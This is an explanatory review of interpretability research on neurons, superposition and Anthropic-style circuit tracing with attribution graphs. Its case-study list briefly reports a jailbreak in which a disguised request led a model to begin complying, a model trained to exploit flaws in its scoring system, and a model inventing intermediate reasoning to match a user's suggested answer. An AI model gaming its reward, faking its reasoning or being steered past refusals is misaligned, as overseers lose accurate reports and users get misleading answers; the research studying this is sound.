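SAE features scored lower than single coordinates on all four variables. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than "neurons", by which they mean any coordinate of any hidden vector. Most of their tests concern the residual stream, whose coordinates are not neurons in the usual sense. The result is therefore evidence against these particular SAEs, but it doesn't show that MLP neurons are good units. DAS did best among the original methods, which suggests that the most useful directions in the residual stream do not line up with its coordinates.

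One team entered the track in the shared task, with two methods that add non-linear functions to DAS during training. The methods improved on DAS by 8 to 12 points on the continent, country and language of cities, but not on the carry. The studies of arithmetic described earlier suggest that Llama may not use a carry. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method can find almost any variable, even one the model does not use, so a high score needs further checks. All of these supervised methods also require researchers to name the variable in advance, whereas SAEs and neurons are supposed to help when nobody knows what to look for.

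### Circuits made of about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues (ICML 2026) argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because they measured neurons in the wrong place. An MLP block in Llama 3.1 8B computes 14,336 neuron activations, then multiplies them by a matrix, the down-projection, to get the 4,096 numbers it adds to the residual stream. Earlier studies used those 4,096 outputs as the "neurons". Each output mixes all the neurons in the block and, like any coordinate of the residual stream, need not mean anything by itself.

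The experiments used subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence types, the circuit consisted of the units with the highest scores on 300 prompt pairs and was tested on 40 others. With integrated gradients, circuits made of neurons measured before the down-projection were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. With RelP, the neuron circuits were about as small as the SAE circuits. About 200 neurons, out of roughly 459,000 in the model, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

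Arora and colleagues also found the advantage over MLP outputs when they searched without corrupted prompts, and in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Making the SAEs wider did not noticeably shrink the circuits built from their features. They add that using neurons introduces no reconstruction error and requires no extra training. They also repeated an Anthropic case study on state capitals using only neurons.

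A small circuit can still be hard for people to understand. Automatic descriptions of the neurons fit the task. Middle-layer neurons on the subject tracked whether the noun was singular or plural, and very late neurons just before the verb tracked which verb form should follow. But the connections were far less compact than the set of neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the best method needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and want better ways to group and describe them. The main test also used short sentences from templates, where a few grammatical distinctions determine the answer.

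### Goodfire's case against superposition

Cammarata makes a broader claim than Arora and colleagues, arguing that neurons are readable in their own right and that the best-known evidence for superposition was a mistake.

Part of his evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image model in which he and his colleagues first studied circuits. *Zoom In* described a car feature that seemed to be spread across several dog neurons, apparently stored there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the structure that superposition predicts. He also trained new versions of the model with an improved architecture, keeping the model size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%.

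The most direct test varied the model's size. Under superposition, a network with too few neurons should store unrelated concepts together. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, Cammarata instead found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, while those in larger networks covered specific kinds of car. This is good evidence about his image models but weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent many more things that rarely occur together. Superposition should help most with such things.

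For language models, he audited Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron in such a model can activate positively or negatively, and he counted each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

These percentages depend on judgement. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it has one job or several depends on how strong an activation must be to count, and on how closely related topics must be to count as one job. He explains many such cases by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends from its original job to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might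 think it combined unrelated things. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and advises against relying on the exact figures.

In his summary of the essay, Africa (*David Africa's Shortform*, 2026) also mentions, as evidence, that SAEs mostly found copies of neurons the model already had. If that holds widely, SAEs would add little to what the neurons show.

Goodfire followed the essay with a more systematic study in November 2026. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this design, each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a component called the router sends each token to only a few of them. The study reports three main results:

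- Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.
- Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others. The researchers determined roles by tracing what activated a neuron and how later components used its output, not only by whether the texts looked similar.
- Descriptions written by AI agents allowed another model to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. For strong activations, simulating the neuron from its description recovered 73% of the recoverable damage that ablating it caused.

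The simulation is the more demanding test of the descriptions. Even a vague description could pass a test against random text, because a neuron described as responding to Colorado, for example, will rarely fire on a random passage. Passages on closely related topics that do not activate the neuron would test the description better. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

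### Replies from sceptics

The essay drew both praise and sharp criticism. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. The same article describes Cammarata's new explanation that the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape common to both. *Zoom In* had explicitly ruled out a subtle resemblance of this kind. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes the claim that most neurons are readable.

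A more detailed reply came from inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which tested whether the sparsity that Goodfire measured in one model also holds in others. The study covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each one, it measured how many neurons the model must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons nevertheless rose in every family without experts:

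| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These figures are consistent with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found, because choosing between "has" and "have" is one narrow behaviour, while the larger numbers are what a model needs to predict ordinary text almost as well as before. The larger numbers suggest that a full explanation of what a model does on a single token would be very long, even if every neuron had a clear meaning.

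The reply also questions the 92.2% figure. Goodfire did not touch one expert that processes every token. Counting that expert, its procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router sorts tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this also happens in Goodfire's model. A 2.9% rise in loss may also matter more than it sounds. Bushnaq points out that the same change in loss can represent very different amounts of lost training compute, depending on how good the model already is.

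Sparsity alone cannot show whether neurons have clear meanings, and inneratom-ai plans a separate study of Cammarata's 90% claim. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that it is also unclear whether the findings apply to models whose architecture is secret. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

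### Where the two sides part

Both sides could be right about different parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress features in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons. The stream needs compression much more. In GPT-2 small, for instance, 36,864 neurons and 144 attention heads all write to a stream of 768 numbers. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the resulting errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. On this view, neurons are suitable nodes for the MLP part of a circuit, but researchers still need learned directions to describe what attention heads read and move. The MIB results fit this view, since directions learned by DAS did better than the stream's coordinates.

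The main disagreement about MLP neurons concerns their weak activations. Goodfire's evidence is best for strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when they activate strongly. But superposition in a large network should produce many small overlaps, which would appear mostly as weak activations. Ignoring these could therefore discard either noise or the evidence that superposition predicts. Ablating them raises loss only slightly, which suggests that most matter little for predicting ordinary text, but they could still matter for some behaviours, especially rare ones.

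One experiment could test superposition directly. Researchers would choose many concepts and look for later components that recover each one from a combination of neurons that mainly represent unrelated things. They would then patch only that combination, leaving the neurons' main signals unchanged, and check whether the model's behaviour changed as if the concept itself had changed. Finding many such cases would show that superposition is real and that the model uses it. Finding almost none after a thorough search would support Cammarata's view.

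Deciding which units make better circuits requires a different comparison. Researchers could build equally faithful circuits from neurons and from transcoder features, using the same model and prompts, and describe both with the same procedure. People or models given only the descriptions would then predict the effects of ablations on new prompts. The better units would be those that allowed more accurate predictions from descriptions of the same total length. Researchers would have to count the transcoders' reconstruction errors against them and include the neurons' weak activations in the test.

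## How does circuit tracing map the computation on a single prompt?

Circuit tracing shows how a model produced one next token. Researchers run the model on a prompt, describe what its MLP blocks compute in terms of learned features, and draw a graph of how those features influenced one another and the output. Unlike most of the search methods described earlier, it doesn't need a corrupted prompt or a dataset of similar sentences. Anthropic published the method in March 2025, building on two methods from 2024.

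### Feature circuits before 2025

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from SAE features. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer in Pythia-70M. Each feature and each SAE's reconstruction error became a node. They used integrated gradients to estimate every node's effect on the output and kept the nodes whose effect exceeded a threshold, then selected edges in a similar way.

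On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 of these nodes recovered most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to recover half. This comparison unfairly favours the features. The "neurons" were coordinates of the vectors that the SAEs rewrite, a choice that Arora and colleagues later criticised. Each error node also carries a whole vector, which is far more than a neuron carries, and removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The circuit that Marks and colleagues explained in detail, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

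Edges between SAE features are also hard to generalise from. If an edge crosses an MLP block, its strength varies with the prompt because it depends on the nonlinear functions of thousands of neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, NeurIPS 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames. Patching might show that this feature activates a later one, but not whether English surnames would do the same. Transcoders avoid this problem because the direct weight between two of their features at the same token does not depend on the prompt.

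Dunefsky and colleagues extended this to connections through attention heads by using the attention weights from the actual run. To build a circuit, they started from one feature, found its largest contributors, then the largest contributors to each of those, and kept only the strongest paths at every step. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) uses the same combination of transcoders and fixed attention weights. The resulting graph is exactly linear, so finding and evaluating a circuit takes only one forward and one backward pass.

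### Training a cross-layer transcoder

The method in Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, starts with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT has a set of features for every layer. Each feature reads the residual stream at its own layer and helps to reconstruct the output of that layer's MLP block and of every later one. If x^ℓ is the stream vector at layer ℓ and y^ℓ is the MLP block's output, then:

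a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′ ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}

training loss = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ · a_i^ℓ)

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. In the second line, a feature in layer 3 has separate decoder weights for the outputs of layers 3, 4, 5 and so on. The penalty uses tanh, which levels off at 1, so it depends mostly on whether a feature is active and barely grows once the activation is strong.

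A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) shortens the graph because its features write to many layers, and models often repeat one step over several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with per-layer transcoders had a seven-step path made up only of Copenhagen features. The CLT collapsed those features into features at layer 1. On one example prompt, the average path from a token to the output took 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a CLT.

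The shortcut can also hide part of the mechanism. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two concepts then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph shows none of this, so it misrepresents the original model if that model also works this way.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token, and a reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active on each token, and an error of 21.7%. Training takes a lot of computation; the researchers estimate that a CLT with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor.

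### The replacement model

Substituting the CLT for all the MLP blocks gives a replacement model. Its attention heads work as usual, but the CLT reconstructs every MLP output. The reconstruction errors build up because the features in each layer read a residual stream that earlier reconstructions have already altered.

For the 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original about 50% of the time. The test used passages from a public dataset and counted only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This selection probably lowered the figure by excluding easy tokens, but it may also have raised it by excluding the original model's mistakes.

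A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, with two changes:

1. They freeze the attention weights and the numbers by which layer normalisation divides, using the values from the original model's run on that prompt.
2. At every layer and token position, they add an error term equal to the MLP block's real output minus the CLT's reconstruction.

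The local replacement model then reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only for that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it. The match is also not evidence that the features are right. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the error terms absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture, so even an untrained transcoder would match exactly. The important measure is how much of the computation runs through features rather than error terms.

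### Computing the edges

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: the tokens' embeddings, the active features, the error terms, and the likeliest output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is the source's activation times a linear weight:

A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

w_{s→t} = Σ_ℓ (W_dec,s^{ℓ_s→ℓ})ᵀ J_ℓ W_enc,t

The sum runs over the layers that s writes to before t reads the residual stream. J_ℓ combines all the linear routes from layer ℓ to t. Some run straight along the stream, and others pass through one or more attention heads with frozen weights. One backward pass from t gives all its incoming edges.

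Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and that a "Texas" feature has three incoming edges:

- from a "Dallas" feature with activation 2.0 and weight 0.6: 2.0 × 0.6 = 1.2
- from a "state" feature with activation 1.0 and weight 0.3: 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.3
- from an error node: 0.1

The total is 1.6. If the feature's threshold is 0.5, its activation is also 1.6. With a weight of 0.5 to the logit for "Austin", it contributes 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 to that logit.

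The edges into a feature always add up to its input because the thresholds are the only nonlinear steps left. The thresholds still matter when predicting the effect of changing a feature. Setting the "Dallas" feature to zero would reduce the input to "Texas" to 0.4, below its threshold, so the contribution of "Texas" to "Austin" would fall from 0.8 to zero.

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues calculate each node's influence on the output. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total entering the same target. In the example, "Dallas" supplies 75% of the input to "Texas", "state" about 19% and the error node about 6%. If "Texas" supplies 80% of the input to "Austin", then "Dallas" has an influence of 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 through that path. If A is the matrix of all these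 shares, adding up paths of every length gives

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, circuit tracing keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence that remains. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges. Because the influence calculation uses absolute values, it measures how strongly a node affects the output but not whether it raises or lowers the answer's logit.

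The same calculation gives two measures of quality. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. If the other 20% of the input to "Austin" comes from an error node, and the tokens fully account for "Dallas" and "state", the score is 0.80 × 0.94, or 0.75. Completeness, a more lenient measure, averages the share of each node's direct input that does not come from errors, giving more weight to influential nodes. Here "Texas" would count as 94% and "Austin" as 80%.

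For one example prompt, the CLT graph had a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for the per-layer transcoder graph. Their completeness scores were similar, at 0.80 and 0.78. CLTs also scored higher on average over a larger set of prompts. Pruning lowers the scores because the removed nodes count as errors. On a prompt about an acronym, the default pruning setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, while a lighter setting left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87.

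A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so researchers group similar features into supernodes by hand. The model completes another acronym prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", with "DAG". This prompt activates three features for the word "digital" in different contexts, but they matter here only because the word starts with D, so the researchers group them into one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

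Grouping features into supernodes is partly a matter of judgement. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed twelve test prompts with "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve, so a "say during" supernode would contain different features on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour their simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem.

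### Testing a graph on the original model

A graph describes the local replacement model, which could reach the same output as the original model by a different mechanism. Researchers therefore treat the graph as a set of hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. In the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of each supernode's activations. Suppressing the features for "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that promote "DA", as expected from the graph.

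These tests are less demanding than they may seem. Attention stays frozen, so if the graph has an edge from feature A to feature B, suppressing A will almost automatically weaken B. Only the later effects, on the features that B activates and on the output, test the graph. The researchers also tried several ranges of layers for each intervention and reported the one with the largest effect. Setting a feature to zero often changed the output too little, so they used negative multiples of its original activation. For one supernode, a factor of −1 had only a minor effect on the output, so they used −5.

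In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in each graph and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are fairly good at showing which features affect which others most.

They are much worse at predicting what happens many layers later. When the researchers made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical). But the normalised squared error was about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew with every further layer. The models differed most in the size of the effects, and larger CLTs did worse. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuit descriptions may be accurate only at a very coarse level.

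### Open tools and open transcoders

Researchers outside Anthropic can use the method through *circuit-tracer*, an open library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) presented at the BlackboxNLP workshop. Given a prompt and a model with matching transcoders, the library computes the graph, prunes it, displays it for annotation and runs interventions. It supports models with up to 14 billion parameters. At its release, the largest of these had only per-layer transcoders, while CLTs were available for models with 1 and 2 billion parameters. People who do not write code can use the library on the website Neuronpedia. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is an open library for training CLTs.

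Work on open models supports the preference for CLTs but suggests a smaller advantage. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, with researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, jointly assessed the method. In their GPT-2 tests, CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically higher. In another experiment, training transcoders to match the original model's predictions more closely reduced the divergence from those predictions from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. A replacement model that imitates the output better therefore does not necessarily give a more complete graph.

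Reconstructing MLP outputs accurately remains difficult. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B and tested several ways of limiting the number of active features. JumpReLU, the method Anthropic chose, left 32% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, and 41% of its features had stopped activating. Zhuo and colleagues instead allowed 360 active features per token and let training distribute them over the 36 layers. This reduced the unexplained variance to 27%, and only 3% of features were inactive. The middle layers were hardest to reconstruct. With an equal number of features in every layer, more than 40% of the variance in layers 15 to 19 remained unexplained. Graphs built with the improved CLT also had higher replacement and completeness scores.

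### What the graph leaves out

Some prompts produce graphs that consist mostly of error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features.

The graph also shows only active features, although a model's answer may depend on a feature being inactive. In Haiku, features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for well-known people suppress them. To find such cases, the researchers compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This comparison requires a second prompt, which circuit tracing otherwise avoids.

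An attribution graph covers one prompt, so it may not reveal the model's general algorithm. The joint assessment compares these graphs to execution traces, which record a program's steps on a single input. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds any two numbers. The assessment also reports that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. For addition, they produce separate features for particular combinations of digits and do not recover the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found.

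Ameisen and colleagues tried to describe the model's computation more generally by studying the connections that stay the same on every prompt. Because millions of features share the residual stream, two features can have a large weight between them even if they never activate together. Emphasizing pairs that often activate together made the connections easier to interpret, but this approach can miss cases where one feature keeps another from activating. Restricting the analysis to addition worked better, and most of those connections made sense.

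### Why attention heads look where they do

Freezing attention causes the most serious omission. A graph shows what information a head moved, but not why the head attended to the token that information came from. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has an edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which shows little more than that the model copied the name. The 2021 framework already explained how induction heads find such a name, so the newer method reveals less than the older one on this prompt.

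Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing step. A head's attention score depends on the stream vectors at two positions. If SAEs rewrite each vector as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms for constants and errors

Here i runs over the features at the position that attends, j runs over those at the position it attends to, and each v is a feature's direction. If each position has 100 active features, a single score has 10,000 terms, which researchers sort by size.

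They also need to know which heads carried each edge. Transcoder graphs make this difficult because an edge can pass through a chain of heads. In a model with 12 heads per layer, each layer offers 13 options (one of the heads, or straight along the stream), so five layers allow 13⁵, or about 371,000, routes. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by placing SAE features on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans just one. A head's share of an edge is then

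a_s · a_t · (v_tᵀ W_OV v_s) · (attention weight from t's position to s's position)

The cost is that edges through MLP blocks are no longer linear, which was the reason for using transcoders in the first place.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, this recovered an induction mechanism. One group of heads attended from the first "Sally" to "Aunt" because a "first name" feature matched a feature for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". These heads recorded at "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers prevented 3–10% of the model's heads from matching the "name of an aunt or uncle" features, the model answered with the names of typical aunts instead of "Sally".

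Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both cases the edges start from similar features on "banana", but the method showed that they pass through different heads, which the earlier graphs could not show. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and the other when it does not. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no.

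Some of the explanation is still missing. Softmax makes positions compete, so a head may attend to one token because its scores elsewhere are low, and researchers have to look for such effects by hand. On a multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues found that heads attended to a "correct answer" feature, but error nodes hid much of the computation that determined which answer was correct. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, a 2026 conference paper, instead looks for a few interpretable directions in which queries and keys align.

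Another option is to replace the attention layers too. An update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread introduced multitoken transcoders, in which each feature has its own attention pattern, a mixture of the original heads' patterns. Kamath and colleagues tried this approach but found that errors accumulated over the layers until error nodes dominated the graph.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace each attention layer with many small attention units, only a few of which are active at a time, to separate behaviours that the original model spreads over several heads. They traced the whole induction circuit in a two-layer model with both attention and MLP blocks replaced, but the model was too weak to show much else. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since released attention and MLP replacements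 for Qwen3-1.7B, which Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page dates to April 2026. Attention units are separate nodes in the resulting graphs, and selecting one lists the pairs of features that made it attend from one token to another, according to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*.

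## What has circuit tracing found, and have others reproduced it?

Anthropic published its main findings alongside the method. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) present ten case studies, mostly of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. Even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The case studies are therefore evidence that certain mechanisms operate on certain prompts, but they do not establish how common those mechanisms are.

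The researchers labelled and grouped the features in each graph before changing them in the original model, so they had less room to choose labels that fitted the results.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may have memorised a similar sentence, or it may first identify the state and then its capital. The graph contains both routes. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. Together with the "Texas" features, these promote "Austin". A direct edge also runs from "Dallas" to "Austin", which suggests a memorised shortcut.

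Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model then named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

The researchers got stronger evidence by replacing the model's representation of the state. They first ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and recorded which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento", so its answer depends on an intermediate representation of the state, not only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin. Swapping in some places that are not US states also worked, but required stronger activations.

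### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku, which writes one token at a time, sometimes chooses the last word of a line of poetry first and writes towards it, rather than improvising the line and looking for a rhyme only at the end. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model writes "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

In the graph for "rabbit", features for the sound of "it" activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These features are active at the line break before the second line. The graph for "like" has a path from the same "rabbit" features to features for comparisons. This suggests that the planned ending also influences the words that lead up to it.

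When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model rewrote the line to end in "habit". They also suppressed both words and activated a "green" feature at different positions in the text, but this changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. When they activated "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. It usually adapted the rest of the line too. For example, after an opening about boxes of books, it described shelves "lined with stories, vibrant and green".

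The 70% figure shows that features at the line break can determine how a line ends. It is weaker evidence that the model normally chooses rhymes there, because the injected words often did not rhyme with the first line. The switch from "rabbit" to "habit" is better evidence, since the model moved to another word that rhymed. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The transcoder may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

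### Adding 36 and 59

For "36+59=", the graph has two main parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer from features such as "add something near 36 to something near 60", which lead to "the sum is near 92". The other computes the last digit exactly. In this path, one feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it activates features for sums ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

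Ameisen and colleagues call the feature for 6 and 9 a lookup-table feature, because it works like one entry in a memorised addition table. They also explain why the model needs such an intermediate step. Suppose a single feature tried to detect every pair that adds up to 5, and its input h were the sum of one contribution from each number. Then

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

Both sides contain the same four contributions, so if the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. A general "sum is 5" feature therefore needs at least one earlier step that combines particular inputs.

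Interventions largely confirmed that the paths are separate. Suppressing the features for a final 6 disrupted the last digit but left the estimate near 92 mostly intact. The model answered 98, as it would if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the specific wrong answers.

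The lookup feature is also active outside arithmetic problems. It responds in tables of astronomical measurements, where the model has to predict when an observation ended, and in citations of the journal *Polymer*, where the model apparently works out the publication year from the volume number and the journal's founding date. For volume 36, replacing the 6-and-9 feature with one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. These results are better evidence of a general addition mechanism than the original prompt alone.

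When the researchers asked the model how it had added the numbers, it described the standard school method of carrying the 1. The graph contained no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from human explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

### Known names and the default refusal

Haiku names basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, it replies with an apology that it cannot find a record of him. The graphs suggest that the default refusal comes from the format of a conversation with an assistant, which activates "can't answer" features regardless of the question. An unfamiliar name strengthens these features, while "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress them for Michael Jordan.

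To test this, the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin. The "can't answer" features weakened, and the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing the "known answer" features on the question about Jordan sometimes made the model's response sound uncertain.

The same mechanism may explain some real errors. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the "known" features were weakly active, perhaps because a familiar name was enough to trigger an answer. Suppressing these features strongly enough led the model to refuse.

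Other results fit this explanation less well. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse to answer about Jordan. Many of the interventions also needed activations far above the features' normal levels, so Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They note that Ferrando and colleagues had already used SAEs to find features for known and unknown entities and shown that these features affect whether a model answers.

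### The other six case studies

- **Several languages:** To find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model used many of the same features for the meaning and separate features for the language. Replacing its "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt produced a synonym in each language.
- **Medical diagnosis:** A description of a pregnant patient's symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, a condition that the prompt did not name, and suppressing them changed which symptom the model suggested asking about.
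- **Refusals:** Features for specific kinds of harm activated general "harmful request" features that promoted a refusal, and the researchers tested this by ablating features on a request to advertise a dangerous mixture of cleaning products.
- **A jailbreak:** When a prompt disguised a harmful request, the model began to comply because it did not connect the disguised subject with the request for instructions, and activating a feature for that combination earlier could make it refuse immediately.
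- **Written reasoning:** When a user suggested an answer to a calculation that the model could not do, the model worked backwards from the suggestion to invent an intermediate result, and suppressing the features for the suggestion changed that result.
- **A hidden goal:** In a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in the system scoring its answers, a feature for those flaws was active in all 100 test conversations, and suppressing this group of features cut the probability of one resulting habit from about 48% to 12%.

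### What reappeared in open models

Neither Haiku's weights nor its transcoder is public, so outsiders can examine the graphs that Anthropic published but cannot repeat the interventions. They also cannot check the success rate on poems, or whether a quarter of prompts is a fair estimate of how often the method works. They can, however, look for similar mechanisms in other models.

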